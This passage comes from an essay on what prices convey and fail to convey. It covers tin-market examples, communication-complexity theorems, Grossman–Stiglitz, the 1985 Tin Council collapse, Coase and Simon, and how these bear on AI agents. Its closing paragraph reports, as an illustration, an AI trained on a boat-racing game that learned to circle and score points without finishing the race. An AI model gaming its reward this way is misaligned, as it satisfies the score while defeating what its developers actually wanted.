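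Jordan uses an example to show why he needs the condition that nobody loses. Everyone acts as though one good, say bread, mattered to them twice as much as it does, and then trades at the prices that balance supply and demand. The result is still efficient, because doubling the weight of bread for everyone doubles the rate at which each person would trade other goods for it, so rates that were equal stay equal. The messages are no larger than a market's, but the allocation is different, and some people may end up worse off than if they had refused to trade.

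Jordan also measured a rival system, which maximizes the sum of the logarithms of everyone's utilities without making anyone worse off. It needs at least *N* × *L* numbers, one more per person than the market does. For a thousand people and 50 goods, that is at least 50,000 instead of 49,000. Competitive prices require the fewest numbers, but the best alternative can require only slightly more, whereas full revelation requires enormously more.

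Albrecht's argument that computing power is irrelevant rests partly on these theorems. It holds within their assumptions, but it doesn't distinguish markets from all kinds of planning. Chander (1983), in *On the Informational Size of Message Spaces for Efficient Resource Allocation*, proved a similar result for a process based on Taylor's proposals for planning a socialist economy. No decentralized process with similar properties can use a smaller message space than this one.

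### Goods that people value in bundles

The theorems so far assume that goods can be divided finely and that preferences and technologies are convex. Convexity means roughly that people like mixtures at least as much as extremes and that returns do not increase with scale. Many important goods don't fit these assumptions. For example, a phone company may want a radio license for one city only if it also gets the license for the next. Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, studied how to allocate such goods when each person knows only their own values and can pay in money. An allocation is then efficient if it has the greatest total value.

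Nisan and Segal (2006) proved that any procedure that always finds an efficient allocation must also reveal supporting prices, meaning prices at which each person would choose what the allocation gives them. They place no restriction on the language people use and assume that everyone tells the truth, so prices are needed even when there are no lies to prevent.

An example from Segal's survey shows how a price can emerge when nobody mentions one. Ann and Ben each value an object at 0, 1, 2 or 3. Ann says only whether her value is high (2 or 3) or low (0 or 1). Ben then decides who gets it. If Ann said "high", he takes it only if his value is 3. If she said "low", he takes it unless his value is 0. The object always goes to someone who values it most, after just two yes-or-no messages. Suppose Ann says "high" and Ben lets her have it. Her value must be at least 2 and his at most 2, so a price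 of 2 would make her willing to buy and him willing to go without.

The general proof uses the same idea. What each person has said leaves a range of values they might have. The proof sets each person's price for switching to an alternative allocation at the most they could gain from the switch, given what they have said, so nobody gains by switching at these prices. For any alternative, the prices cannot add up to more than zero across everyone. If they did, some set of values consistent with everything said would make the alternative better, and the procedure would have chosen the wrong allocation.

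When people value goods in bundles, prices can become very complicated. Suppose one phone company values two licenses at $3 million together but at nothing separately, while another needs only one and values either at $2 million. The first company should get both. But to keep the second company from buying a license, each must cost at least $2 million, so the pair costs at least $4 million and the first company won't buy it. Separate prices for the two licenses therefore can't work, and the prices have to vary by bundle and by buyer. For example, the first company could face a price of $2.5 million for the pair and $0 for a single license, while the second faces $2.25 million for either or both.

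With *L* items there are 2^*L* − 1 possible bundles, and Nisan and Segal proved that a procedure guaranteeing full efficiency must, in the worst case, reveal a price for every one of them. That is as much information as one bidder's complete valuations, and with 30 items it means more than a billion prices. Accepting less than full efficiency does not help much. With two bidders, selling everything as one lot to the higher bidder guarantees at least half of the greatest possible total value. For 40 items, guaranteeing any larger share takes at least 16 gigabytes of messages, which Nisan and Segal calculate would take 164 years to type without stopping.

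These figures describe the worst case, when bidders may have any pattern of values. Much less communication is needed if the items are substitutes, meaning that a rise in one item's price never makes a buyer want another item less. One price per item is then enough, and finding those prices takes a manageable amount of communication. Licenses that complement each other, as in the phone example, are not substitutes. Identical items also require much less communication if a small loss of efficiency is acceptable. Perfect efficiency may require as many numbers as there are items, but getting within any chosen percentage of it takes messages whose length grows only with the logarithm of the number of items.

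Segal also points out that prices are unnecessary if being right most of the time is enough. Suppose a road would serve 1,000 residents, each with an independent 60% chance of valuing it at $1 and otherwise valuing it at nothing. If the road costs just under $500, building it without asking anyone is almost certainly efficient, since the expected benefit is $600. Proving this with prices would mean identifying 500 residents who would each pay $1. Only someone who already knows the 60% figure can skip that step, so in this case a general fact about the population replaces both the prices and the local knowledge.

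Hayek's comparison of a manager to someone watching a few dials fits tin much better than radio licenses. A tin user faces diminishing returns and can buy any amount, so one price sums up everything elsewhere that matters to today's order. Someone assembling scarce parts that are useless separately, as a bidder for radio licenses might be, may need a separate price for every combination.

### Splitting a large problem with prices

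The theorems establish how many numbers are needed to confirm that a proposed allocation is efficient. They don't cover how to find an efficient allocation, which Segal notes can take exponentially more messages than confirming one. One way to search is to guess the prices and then correct them.

Mathematicians use the same method, called dual decomposition, to break up large optimization problems. Suppose a factory group has 80 units of tin to divide between two workshops. One makes goods worth 20√*x* from *x* units, and the other makes goods worth 40√*y* from *y* units. Headquarters wants the largest value of 20√*x* + 40√*y* with *x* + *y* = 80. The shared supply ties the two decisions together. Headquarters can separate them by charging each workshop an internal price *w* and asking it to maximize

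20√*x* − *wx* for the small workshop, and 40√*y* − *wy* for the large one.

Each problem involves only one workshop. The small workshop orders (10/*w*)² units and the large one orders (20/*w*)². Headquarters starts at $2 and raises the price by one cent for each unit ordered beyond the 80 it has, or lowers it by one cent for each unit left over.

| Round | Price | Small workshop orders | Large workshop orders | Total | Shortage |
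|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.00 | 25.0 | 100.0 | 125.0 | 45.0 |
| 2 | $2.45 | 16.7 | 66.6 | 83.3 | 3.3 |
| 3 | $2.483 | 16.2 | 64.9 | 81.1 | 1.1 |

The next price is $2.494, and the sequence approaches $2.50, where the workshops order 16 and 64 units. Their goods are then worth $400 in total, compared with about $379 if headquarters had given each workshop 40 units. At $2.50, one more unit of tin would add the same value, $2.50, in either workshop. Hayek took this equality of rates from economic theory as the mark of the best allocation. He also thought that a single controlling mind would have to attach a number like this internal price to each scarce resource.

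Neither workshop learns anything about the other, and headquarters never sees the formulas. It sees only its own stock and the orders, and even with a million workshops it would need only the total of the orders. But headquarters must choose how far to move the price. If it moved by five cents per unit instead of one, the price would jump from $2 to $4.25, fall to about $1.63 and then rise to about $7, with each swing larger than the last. In this example, any step larger than about three cents per unit overshoots by more than the original error. To choose a good step, headquarters needs a rough idea of how strongly orders respond to the price, or else enough time to adjust the price in small steps.

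Something therefore has to adjust the prices, such as a loop in a computer program, Lange's planning board or traders who notice their stock running low. Segal reports that this adjustment converges quickly when goods are substitutes, because a suitable process can keep moving prices in one direction. Quick convergence is not guaranteed in general. Nisan and Segal constructed allocation problems that people could solve with a short exchange of other kinds of messages, but that would take exponentially many rounds if people could only be asked what they would buy at given prices. The task may be easier within one organization. Groves and Radner, who studied how managers can coordinate by exchanging messages, describe convergence there as a simpler question than price stability in a model of an entire economy.

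With enough firms, even the rounds of adjustment can be unnecessary. Groves and Hart, in *Efficiency of Resource Allocation by Uninformed Demand*, studied a large team of firms that draw on a common stock. Each firm sends one order, based only on local information. The allocator fills orders in full until the stock runs out, and the remaining firms get nothing. Groves and Hart proved that if the firms calculate their orders appropriately, then as the number of firms grows, output per firm approaches the most that any rule could achieve, even one based on a complete exchange of information.

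This is probably because the differences between thousands of firms average out, which makes total demand almost predictable. Tin workshops could use such a rule if they knew from experience that about $2.50 balanced supply and demand in an ordinary month. Each would order what it would buy at that price, and the total would come close to the stock. A flooded mine would upset this because it cuts the supply for all of them at once, so the effect does not average out. Their orders would still reflect the old price, and they would need a new one to know how far to cut back.

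## What a price leaves out

The tin firm ordered well without knowing whether a flood or the alloy makers had made tin scarce, because it was small, was deciding only for the present, paid for all its effects on other people and could rely on its suppliers. A firm that doesn't meet one of these conditions usually has a reason to learn more than the price, and how much more depends on the condition.

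### Decisions that outlast a price

Suppose the firm needs 16 units a year while tin costs $2.50, and it can pay $12 for a machine that lets it use a substitute at $2.20 a unit. The machine saves 30 cents a unit, or $4.80 a year. Once tin returns to $2, the substitute costs more than tin, so the firm stops using the machine. The firm loses $7.20 on the machine if the high price lasts one year and gains $7.20 if it lasts four.

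The cause of the price rise now matters. Say the mine's owner needs a year to pump out the flood, while the alloy makers will keep buying for four years. The manager thinks the two causes are equally likely.

| What the manager does | Gain after a flood | Gain if alloy makers arrived | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never buys the machine | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Buys it at once | −$7.20 | $7.20 | $0 |
| Waits a year and buys if tin still costs $2.50 | $0 | $2.40 | $1.20 |
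| Finds out the cause, then decides | $0 | $7.20 | $3.60 |

A manager who watches only the price can still gain $1.20 on average by waiting, because if the price is still high after a year, the flood can't be the cause. But he misses the first year's savings. Knowing the cause from the start would be worth another $2.40 to him, so that is the most he should pay to find out.

A futures market could spare him the trouble. A futures contract fixes a price today for goods to be delivered later. If people could trade tin for delivery two, three and four years ahead, those who knew about the flood would expect tin to be cheap by then, and their trades would keep the later prices near $2. If alloy makers were the cause, the later prices would stay near $2.50. He could use these prices as the coffee importer could use a supplier's quote for next week.

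Real futures markets rarely extend that far ahead. On the London Metal Exchange, a tin futures contract usually ran for three months (Mallory 1990, *Conduct Unbecoming*). Three-month prices help a firm decide whether to stock up now, but they are little help in deciding whether to buy a machine that needs two and a half years to pay for itself. A promise of tin in four years is also only as reliable as the seller, and no contract can provide for everything that might go wrong in the meantime.

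Now suppose everyone knows the alloy makers will stay for four years, and all 100 firms can buy the machine. Each firm that switches to the substitute leaves more tin for the others, so the price of tin falls. After eight firms have switched, tin costs about $2.40, and each of the eight gains 67 cents over the four years. If a ninth switches, the price drops to about $2.38 and all nine lose money. After 23 have switched, tin costs no more than the substitute and the machines save nothing. If all 100 managers knew the cause of the shortage but based their decisions on the current price of $2.50, they would all buy the machine and lose money.

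These managers understand the tin market, but they don't know one another's plans. Hayek (1937) had made this problem the main subject of *Economics and knowledge*, eight years before his article on prices. He argued that an economy is in equilibrium when people's plans are compatible, so that each person's plan includes the actions that other people's plans rely on. In his example, brickmakers and plumbers produce materials for a certain number of houses while buyers save up for theirs. If the materials and the savings are for different numbers of houses, somebody's plans will fail even if nothing unexpected happens. *Hayek’s Epistemic Theory of Industrial Fluctuations* finds that his later theory of booms and slumps rests on the same conception of equilibrium, in which people's knowledge is well coordinated.

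Prices can supply some of this information. If the 100 managers could trade tin several years ahead, each firm that bought a machine would stop ordering tin for later delivery. Prices for those deliveries would settle near $2.39, where the machine just pays for itself, and the remaining firms would have no reason to buy one. Without such prices, the managers need some other source of information about each other, such as the trade press or the machine salesman's order book. Hayek remarked that economic theory contained very little about the press and other institutions that exist to communicate knowledge.

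Hayek was more cautious about prices in 1937 than in 1945. Economists had come to stress only people's knowledge of prices, which he called "only a very small section of the problem of knowledge". The larger part was knowing how people can obtain and use different goods. He admitted that he knew little about how people learn, or about the conditions under which their expectations come to agree. The 1945 article's comparison to an engineer watching dials explains how someone can adjust to a change in scarcity, but not how a hundred engineers avoid building the same thing.

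### Buyers large enough to move the price

The tin firm has so far been too small to affect the price. Suppose instead that it is the only buyer and that suppliers will sell it *x* units at a price of 1 + 0.04*x* dollars each. If it treats the price as given, it ends up buying 25 units at $2 and keeps $50, as before.

It can do better if it knows how the price responds. Its profit is then

20√*x* − (1 + 0.04*x*)*x*

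which is largest at about 17.4 units. The firm makes goods worth less, but it pays only $1.70 a unit and keeps $53.90. Its suppliers lose about $6.40, more than the $3.90 it gains.

The same knowledge is worth far less to a small buyer. The table compares markets with 1, 10 and 100 identical buyers, with supply proportional to the number of buyers. In each case, one buyer allows for its effect on the price while the others keep buying 25 units each.

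| Buyers in the market | Units that this buyer orders | Its extra profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.4 | $3.90 |
| 10 | 23.0 | $0.10 |
| 100 | 24.8 | $0.001 |

Postlewaite and Roberts (1976), in *The Incentives for Price-Taking Behavior in Large Exchange Economies*, showed that the most any one consumer can gain by manipulating the price goes to zero as the number of consumers grows. Their result holds if the economy grows by adding copies of the same consumers, or if it approaches one in which small changes in circumstances cause only small changes in equilibrium prices. Rustichini (1990), in *Convergence to Price-Taking Behavior in a Simple Market*, studied a market with *m* buyers and *m* sellers who each know only their own valuation. These traders misreport what they are willing to pay or accept, but the amount shrinks in proportion to 1/*m* and its effect in proportion to 1/*m*². The argument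 fails when there are few traders, as the economist Marek Weretka points out.

A trader who buys little can also affect the price because of what she knows. If one of the 100 tin buyers is known to have a cousin at the flooded mine, the others will watch her orders, and she can move the price by ordering less than she wants. *On Price-Taking Behavior in Asymmetric Information Economies* calls this influence informational size. It shows that when only a few producers have private information, they have an incentive to distort their behavior, so the market may not reveal everything they know. As the economy grows by adding copies of its existing participants, each producer's informational size shrinks.

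At first, the single buyer has to model very little of the world. It needs to know that each extra unit raises the price by four cents, which it can learn by ordering 20 units one year and 25 the next and comparing the prices. That works only if nothing else changes between the two years. If a mine closes, the firm needs to know about it to separate the effect of the closure from the effect of its own order. Its suppliers may also realize that they have only one customer and hold tin back, and then the firm needs some idea of what they know and how long they can wait.

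An agent that bought tin for all 100 firms would be in the single buyer's position and would gain about $390 from knowing the supply curve, while the firms buying separately would gain about 12 cents in total. The knowledge becomes worth collecting even though nothing about tin has changed, which matters for AI agents that may act for many clients at once.

### The tin market before October 1985

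Mallory's history of the International Tin Council shows what can happen when a large trader tries to hold up a price. The Council, which ran a treaty between tin-producing and tin-consuming states, tried to keep the price within a chosen range by limiting members' exports and by buying tin for its own stockpile or selling from it. In 1981 world consumption fell to 85 percent of production, but the Council raised its price range. In 1982 it bought more than 51,000 tonnes, over a quarter of what the world used in a normal year.

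Anyone who took the price as a sign of scarcity would have concluded that the world needed more tin. Producers outside the treaty expanded. Brazil raised its exports by more than half in 1984, smugglers in Southeast Asia sold about as much as Brazil did, and Canada expected to open its first tin mine in 1985. Futures prices were not an independent check, because the Council was also trading futures to influence the market.

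The Council had borrowed heavily, mostly in pounds, to defend a minimum price set in Malaysian ringgit. The ringgit followed the US dollar, so when the dollar rose, the minimum went from about £7,000 a tonne in July 1982 to over £10,000 in early 1985, although nothing about tin had changed to justify it. In October 1985 the Council ran out of money, owing banks and metal brokers £900 million. The price collapsed, and mine closures put tens of thousands of miners out of work. *The Collapse of the International Tin Agreement* (1986) concluded that such agreements can survive only if they set realistic prices and control a large share of production.

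A cannery that bought its tin each week lost little by not knowing this. It paid more than it would have without the Council, but knowing why would not have lowered the price. Investors in a new mine, and others who had to decide years ahead, needed to know about the Council's debts and the exchange rates that were making those debts worse. Brokers needed to know whether the Council would honor its trades. The Exchange did not guarantee trades then, so each broker bore the risk of default itself and could not tell from the price of tin how large that risk was.

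### Effects that nobody charges for

In all these cases, an agent loses money by relying too much on the price. Externalities, which are effects on others that prices don't reflect, are different because an agent that ignores them may lose nothing.

Suppose the waste from each unit of tin the firm melts goes into a river and costs a fishery downstream 50 cents. At a price of $2.50, the firm still buys 16 units and makes a $40 profit, while the fishery loses $8. If the firm had to pay for the damage, each unit would cost it $3 and it would buy about 11. Its profit before paying for the damage would fall by $1.11, but the fishery's losses would fall by $2.44.

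The price of tin is still a sufficient signal for the firm's profit. The manager can do his job very well, by his owners' measure, without knowing that the fishery exists, so this failure gives him no reason to build a larger model. Other people, however, have reason to wish that he had one or that he faced a different price.

A firm may need to know more about the outside world when other people's actions affect it directly. If a tannery upstream fouls the water that cools the firm's furnace, the manager will notice the dirty water, which is a local fact. But to predict next month's water, he has to know something about the tannery's plans, because no price carries that information to him.

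Economists describe both as missing markets. Nobody owns the clean water, so nobody can sell it, and there is no price for the manager to watch. A tax of 50 cents on each unit of waste would supply one. The tax office would have to know what a unit of waste costs the fishery, but not how the furnace works, and the manager would have to know only the tax. That keeps much of the economy of knowledge that Hayek admired. It also assumes that the damage is easy to measure. If the damage varied with the season, the depth of the river and the waste from other firms, the officials would face a knowledge problem in setting the tax.

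A contributor to Liberty Matters (2017), an online discussion series, argues that pointing to market failures misunderstands both how Hayek thought markets work and why he valued them. On this view, theorists in Hayek's tradition care less about whether the allocation at one moment is efficient than about how people coordinate over time, discover new knowledge and adapt to change. This is a reasonable defense of markets, though it doesn't solve the fishery's problem. It also weakens the use of Hayek against the argument that a capable AI must model the whole world, because if markets are valuable for what people in them discover, some of those people must be looking at more than prices.

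### Why somebody has to know more than the price

Finding things out costs money, and a price that gave away everything would leave nobody with a reason to spend it. Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, turned this into a model. Traders in the model divide their money between a safe asset and a risky one, whose return is

*u* = θ + ε

A trader can learn θ by paying a cost *c*, but nobody can learn ε in advance. Traders who pay for this information buy more of the risky asset when θ is high, which pushes up its price. The others see only the price, but they know from experience that a high price tends to go with a high return, so they learn something about θ for free. They can't learn θ exactly, because the supply of the asset also varies and they don't see it. This unseen variation is called noise, and because of it a high price might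 reflect either a high θ or a small supply.

If few people pay for information, the price reflects little of it, and paying is worthwhile. As more people pay, the price reveals more to everyone else and the advantage shrinks. Traders are identical at the start, so the process stops when those who pay and those who don't are equally well off. In the case that Grossman and Stiglitz worked out in full, this happens when

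Var(*u* | price) = *e*^(2*ac*) × Var(*u* | θ)

The left side is the remaining variance of the return for someone who sees only the price. Var(*u* | θ) is the remaining variance for someone who has paid for information, and *a* measures how much traders dislike risk. If *ac* is 0.05, people who rely on the price face about 10.5% more variance than those who have paid. If θ and ε also vary equally, the price captures about 89% of the variation in θ. Cheaper information makes the price more informative. More noise doesn't change how informative the price is, because it leads more people to pay for information, which exactly offsets the added noise.

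Without noise, the model has no stable outcome as long as information is worth its cost to the first buyer. Everyone could infer θ from the price, so anyone who had paid to learn it could stop paying and do just as well. But if nobody paid, the price would contain no information and somebody would gain by paying. Grossman and Stiglitz concluded that prices cannot perfectly reflect information that is costly to get.

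Grossman and Stiglitz could prove their detailed predictions only for a special case, in which traders have one particular attitude to risk and the distributions are bell-shaped. The basic conflict, that the more prices reveal, the less traders gain by gathering information, doesn't depend on those details. It also fits Hayek, whom they cite for the point that markets matter only when information is costly.

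The same reasoning explains why the tin manager won't find a futures price for every year and every contingency. If all those markets existed, people would have too little reason to use them. Grossman had earlier studied a storable commodity whose current price left traders with different beliefs about its future price, which gave them a reason to open a futures market. But uninformed traders could then learn from both prices, which together removed the noise. Traders no longer had a reason to pay for information, and because their beliefs no longer differed, they had no reason to trade. Grossman and Stiglitz argue that there can't be a market for every possible state of the world, and that competitive equilibrium can exist only because the cost of running markets limits their number.

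### Acting acceptably and excelling

Saying that the shopkeeper "does well" on little knowledge can mean that he acts acceptably or that he excels. An agent acts acceptably if it does about as well as others who have the same equipment and see the same prices. It excels if it does better than they do, even after paying for what it knows. The tin manager who cuts his order to 16 units acts acceptably, as do 99 others. Price-taking alone earns him the ordinary return, because his rivals see the same $2.50.

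The whole-world modeling argument is about excelling, so Hayek's shipper with the half-empty steamers is a better example to set against it than his tin users. So are his estate agent, who knows about temporary opportunities, and his arbitrageur, who profits from price differences between places. All three earn extra by knowing something that the price doesn't show. Suppose the going rate for freight is $20 a ton and a steamer is leaving tomorrow with an empty hold. Its owner will take anything above $5, and a merchant has goods that he would send for $15 but not for $20. No published price shows that a bargain is possible, but the shipper can arrange one at $10 because he knows the captain and the merchant.

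The shipper knows a few ports very well, down to who is short of cargo this week, and he doesn't have to know why freight costs $20. So excelling requires knowledge beyond the price, but that doesn't mean the knowledge has to be broad. In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, traders who pay for information end up no better off than the rest, since they all pay the same amount. To come out ahead, a trader would have to get information for less than others pay. The shipper can do this because he spends his days on the docks, where he learns about empty holds.

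Much of the profit in ordinary business seems to come from this kind of depth. Hayek noted that firms with the same technical facilities can have very different costs, and that keeping costs down takes up much of a manager's energy. In the tin example, suppose the manager finds a way to run the furnace that makes the goods from any amount of tin worth 10% more, or 22√*x* instead of 20√*x*. With tin at $2.50, his yearly profit rises from $40 to $48.40, while knowing why tin had become scarce was worth $2.40 one time. The figures are invented, but an agent should make the same comparison when deciding where to look next.

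Competition also erodes the value of broad knowledge faster than that of local knowledge. Every coffee trader with a weather service can see a frost in Brazil, so by the time an importer has studied it, the price probably reflects it, while facts about her own roasting machine stay private. To profit from the frost, she would have to understand it earlier or better than full-time specialists. If she can't, she may do better to buy their forecast.

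Broad knowledge matters more once firms have nearly mastered their specialized work. A furnace can't turn a kilo of tin into more than a kilo of tin products, and each improvement is harder than the last. Once several firms run their furnaces almost perfectly, the remaining differences between them come from other decisions, such as whether to buy the machine. "Excelling" means doing better than rivals, so the knowledge it takes depends on what the rivals have already learned. An AI that mastered the furnace in a week would reach this point much sooner than a person who needed twenty years, and it might also find facts about mines and exchange rates easy to learn. That strengthens the case for a broad model, but Grossman and Stiglitz's argument limits the gain, because if many such agents learned these facts easily, prices would come to reflect what they knew.

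Some opportunities also can't be seen by people who know only one field. Someone who discovers a new use for tin has to know something about both tin and the industry that could use it. Hayek noted in 1937 that an economy can be in equilibrium only because some people have no chance to learn facts that would change their plans. A firm may go on buying tin for years because nobody in its trade has heard of the substitute. He thought that a good overall result would probably require each alternative use of a resource to be known to at least some of its owners. In most cases, he expected it to be enough if a certain margin of people in each field had the relevant knowledge among them. This requires some people whose knowledge overlaps, but nobody who knows everything. An agent that knew two or three fields well could profit by filling that role.

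By Mallory's account, the Tin Council's bank loans and extensive futures trading were both public knowledge before it collapsed, but few people knew how they added up. The Bank of England, which had no authority over metals trading but watched London's financial markets as a whole, was among the first to worry. It only expressed its concern discreetly. Many of the Council's creditors had treated it as an excellent risk, and some failed to cut their lending even after an official warning months before the collapse. But a trader who had added up the Council's debts and acted on the total could have beaten specialists who knew much more about tin.

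Adding up those debts took knowledge of one organization's accounts, the tin surplus and the exchange rate between the pound and the ringgit. That is more than a shipper needs to know, but far less than a model of the whole world. How much someone needs to know depends mainly on the job. A cannery that buys tin weekly needs almost none of this information, while a firm deciding whether to open a mine needs most of it, along with a view of what tin will be useful for in twenty years. It is hard to say in advance which parts of the world are irrelevant to that forecast.

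## Contracts, firms and technical standards as substitutes for knowledge

A firm can use the price of tin to decide how much to buy, but the price doesn't show whether the metal is pure, whether the seller owns it or whether it will arrive. The brokers who traded with the Tin Council knew the price, and the Council still left them unpaid. Buyers cover these gaps by other means, such as contracts, certificates and technical standards.

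### An order for 500 shafts

Suppose a twelve-person firm makes water pumps and needs 500 steel shafts to its own design. The owner sends a drawing to a machine shop she has never visited. The drawing gives the length and diameter and cites one published standard for the grade of steel and another for the screw thread at the end. The shop offers to make the shafts for $8 each, and she and the shop sign a contract that fixes the price, the delivery date and the refund for any shaft of the wrong size. The steel comes with a laboratory's test certificate. The owner pays through her bank's software and asks an employee to fit the shafts.

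| Institution | What its user must know | What its user can ignore | What must hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property rights | That the shop may sell the steel | Who owned the steel before | The law settles who owns what |
| Contract and courts | The terms, and roughly how a court would treat a breach | The shop's motives and other customers | A court can find the shop, establish the facts and make it pay |
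| Certificate or licence | Who issued it and what it covers | How the laboratory tests steel | The issuer is competent and has a reason to be honest |
| Technical standard | Which thread and which grade to ask for | How the shop cuts threads and how the mill makes steel | The standard covers every property the pump depends on |
| Software interface | Which commands the bank accepts | The bank's code | The code does what its description promises, even after an update |
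| Orders inside a firm | The order and the limits of the job | Why the owner wants it done | The owner knows enough to give sensible orders, and the employee follows them |

All of these institutions still require some knowledge. The owner has to know what a thread standard is and roughly how contracts work, but she can learn this once and use it with every supplier instead of studying each one separately.

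### Why so much can stay hidden

An interface works only if what lies behind it affects the user in only a few ways. *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), by the social scientist Herbert Simon, explains why this is often so. Simon's example is a building with perfect insulation on the outside, good insulation between rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. Suppose that the temperature at first varies widely from cubicle to cubicle, and that the difference between two cubicles in one room halves every hour, while the difference between two rooms halves every two days. After six hours, a 16-degree difference between cubicles has shrunk to a quarter of a degree, but the same difference between rooms is still nearly 15 degrees. From then on, one thermometer per room is enough to describe how the building's temperature changes.

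Simon called such systems nearly decomposable. Each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and over the long run depends on them only in aggregate. A room's temperature, for example, depends on the average temperature next door but not on which of the cubicles there is warmest. The room averages are nearly lumpable, since knowing the temperature of each cubicle would barely improve a prediction of them.

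He thought that economies have this structure, with the price of a commodity depending significantly on only a few other commodities and on some overall measures, such as the average price level. Consumption is the exception because it has strong links to most industries. Hayek's side can therefore answer the premise that everything affects everything by saying that the effects exist, but most of them are weak or slow, or reach an agent only as totals.

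That is an empirical claim, and Simon noted that only a tiny fraction of conceivable systems are nearly decomposable. He used a story about two watchmakers to explain why we should still expect to find them. Hora builds his watches from stable subassemblies of ten pieces. Tempus adds 1,000 parts one at a time, and his whole unfinished watch falls apart whenever the phone rings. If there is a 1% chance of a call while either man adds a part, Simon estimated that Tempus needs about four thousand times as long to make a watch. (Counting every part each man has to fit gives about two thousand, which hardly weakens the point.) Most complex things that have had time to form were therefore built from stable parts.

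Simon also raised the possibility that important systems without this structure escape our notice, because following them would take more memory and calculation than people have. An AI with more of both might find useful connections where people see separate parts, which would be a reason for it to model more of the world.

Engineers can create the separation deliberately. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, compared two designs for a small program that prints an index. The program takes lines of text, makes new versions of each line by repeatedly moving its first word to the end, and lists them all alphabetically. From "price of tin" it also produces "of tin price" and "tin price of". In the conventional design, each module carries out one step, and its programmer must know how the text is laid out in memory. In Parnas's design, a single module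 stores the text, and the others obtain a character by giving its line, word and position. If the programmers later pack the characters differently, they have to change every module in the conventional design but only one in Parnas's.

Parnas's rule, which he called information hiding, was that an interface should reveal as little as possible about a module's inner workings. He admitted that his own design broke this rule by fixing the order in which the versions of a line appeared. The other modules didn't need a fixed order, and requiring one ruled out some good ways of building the program. The pump maker would make the same mistake if her drawing required a particular lathe. She would have to learn about lathes, and the shop couldn't replace its machine without consulting her.

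### Buying the shafts or hiring a machinist

The owner could also stop buying shafts and hire someone to make them. In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the British economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist if prices can coordinate production. A worker who changes departments usually does so because a manager ordered it, not because a price changed. Coase answered that using the market has costs, because buyers have to find out the relevant prices and negotiate a contract for each exchange. An employment contract replaces many such contracts with one, in which the worker agrees to follow directions within set limits. The employer can then decide the details once she knows what she wants.

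Suppose each order costs the pump maker $150 of her time. A single order for 500 shafts then costs $4,150 in total. If she keeps changing the design and orders ten shafts a week for 50 weeks, the 500 shafts cost $11,500. A part-time machinist would cost $9,500 a year, including materials. She should buy the shafts if the design is settled and hire the machinist if it changes every week. The machinist would need each new drawing, but not the reasons for the change.

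Coase also asked why one enormous firm doesn't produce everything. He argued that as a firm grows, organizing another transaction tends to cost more and its head tends to use resources less well. A firm therefore expands until organizing one more transaction costs it as much as buying in the market, or as much as it would cost another firm. These costs rise faster when the work is varied or spread over many places, or when prices are likely to change. This resembles Hayek's problem, since someone who directs a hundred workshops needs to know something about each of them.

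Much of economic life takes place under orders. Simon (1991), in *Organizations and Markets*, thought that modern industrial societies were better described as organizational economies than as market economies. He imagined a visitor from Mars whose telescope showed firms as solid green areas and market transactions as red lines between them. Collins, in *The importance of firms*, notes that most workers in developed economies work inside firms, where decisions typically depend on who has the right to make them. The shopkeeper's invoice therefore reflects much coordination that didn't happen through prices. Orders also leave things out, and loyalty can help fill the gaps. For example, a machinist who cares about the firm will mention that the new drawing looks wrong. Naidu, in *What Simon Says*, counts inspiring loyalty and group identity among the roles of organizations that Simon stressed.

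AI could move the boundary between firms and markets. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) argue that the obstacles to unlimited firm growth seem to be human: people communicate slowly, know more than they can tell, and mostly dislike work. If AI agents share information almost instantly and don't shirk, a firm could manage many more kinds of work and save money by doing them in one organization (economies of scope). Hadfield and Koh describe a model in which an economy of many specialized firms suddenly shifts to a few large firms spread across many industries, as organizational costs fall and markets come to value similar capabilities.

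Coase pointed out that the telephone lowers the cost of both using the market and managing at a distance, so its effect on the size of firms depends on which cost falls more. The same is true of AI. If an AI could find a machine shop and agree terms for $2 instead of $150, the cost of the pump maker's weekly orders would fall to $4,100, and she would no longer want to employ the machinist. The choice between one general AI system and many specialized services involves a similar comparison of costs.

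### How the interfaces fail

A certificate saves the pump maker from testing the steel, but the laboratory can make mistakes, and it may have reasons to please the mill that pays it. Suppose a batch of bad steel would cost her $6,000 in broken pumps, and her own test would cost $200. If 1% of certificates are wrong, trusting them costs her an average of $60 a batch, which is less than the test. If 5% are wrong, trusting them costs her $300, and she should test. So she needs some idea of how often the laboratory is wrong, though she doesn't need to know how it works.

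Standards fail differently, because they can leave out a property that later matters. The standard for her steel might cover strength but not resistance to salt water, and this might cause no trouble for years, until she began selling pumps to fishing boats. The steel could then corrode even though the shop had met its contract and the certificate was accurate. Because the standard let her ignore how the steel was made, she wouldn't have known about the weakness. Switching to another supplier that used the same standard wouldn't help, and every other manufacturer that relied on it for boats would have the same problem.

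A contract cannot cover every event, and often it isn't worth trying. Suppose there are 300 unlikely events that could each spoil the order, such as a strike at the steel mill or a fire at the shop. Each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening and would cost the owner $5,000. A clause to cover one of them would save her $5 on average but cost $100 in legal fees, so she should leave it out. Leaving out all 300 clauses saves $30,000 in fees at an expected cost of $1,500. But if the events are independent, there is about a 26% chance that at least one will happen.

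Economists call a contract with such gaps incomplete. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, list other reasons for the gaps. The parties may fail to imagine an event, or an outsider may be unable to verify whether it happened. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate. Even a contract that looks complete may not be. In their example, a buyer promises $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday. Neither party means that the buyer must pay for rotten peas, or that the seller must deliver if a hurricane destroys the crop.

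### From contracts to reward functions

Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, were interested in contracts because AI developers face a problem similar to that of people who write contracts. Developers train an AI with a reward function, a rule that scores what the AI does, and the AI learns to get high scores. OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing video game, and it learned to circle and hit the targets that earned points without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that such errors in reward functions are routine and largely unavoidable, for much the same reasons that contracts are incomplete.

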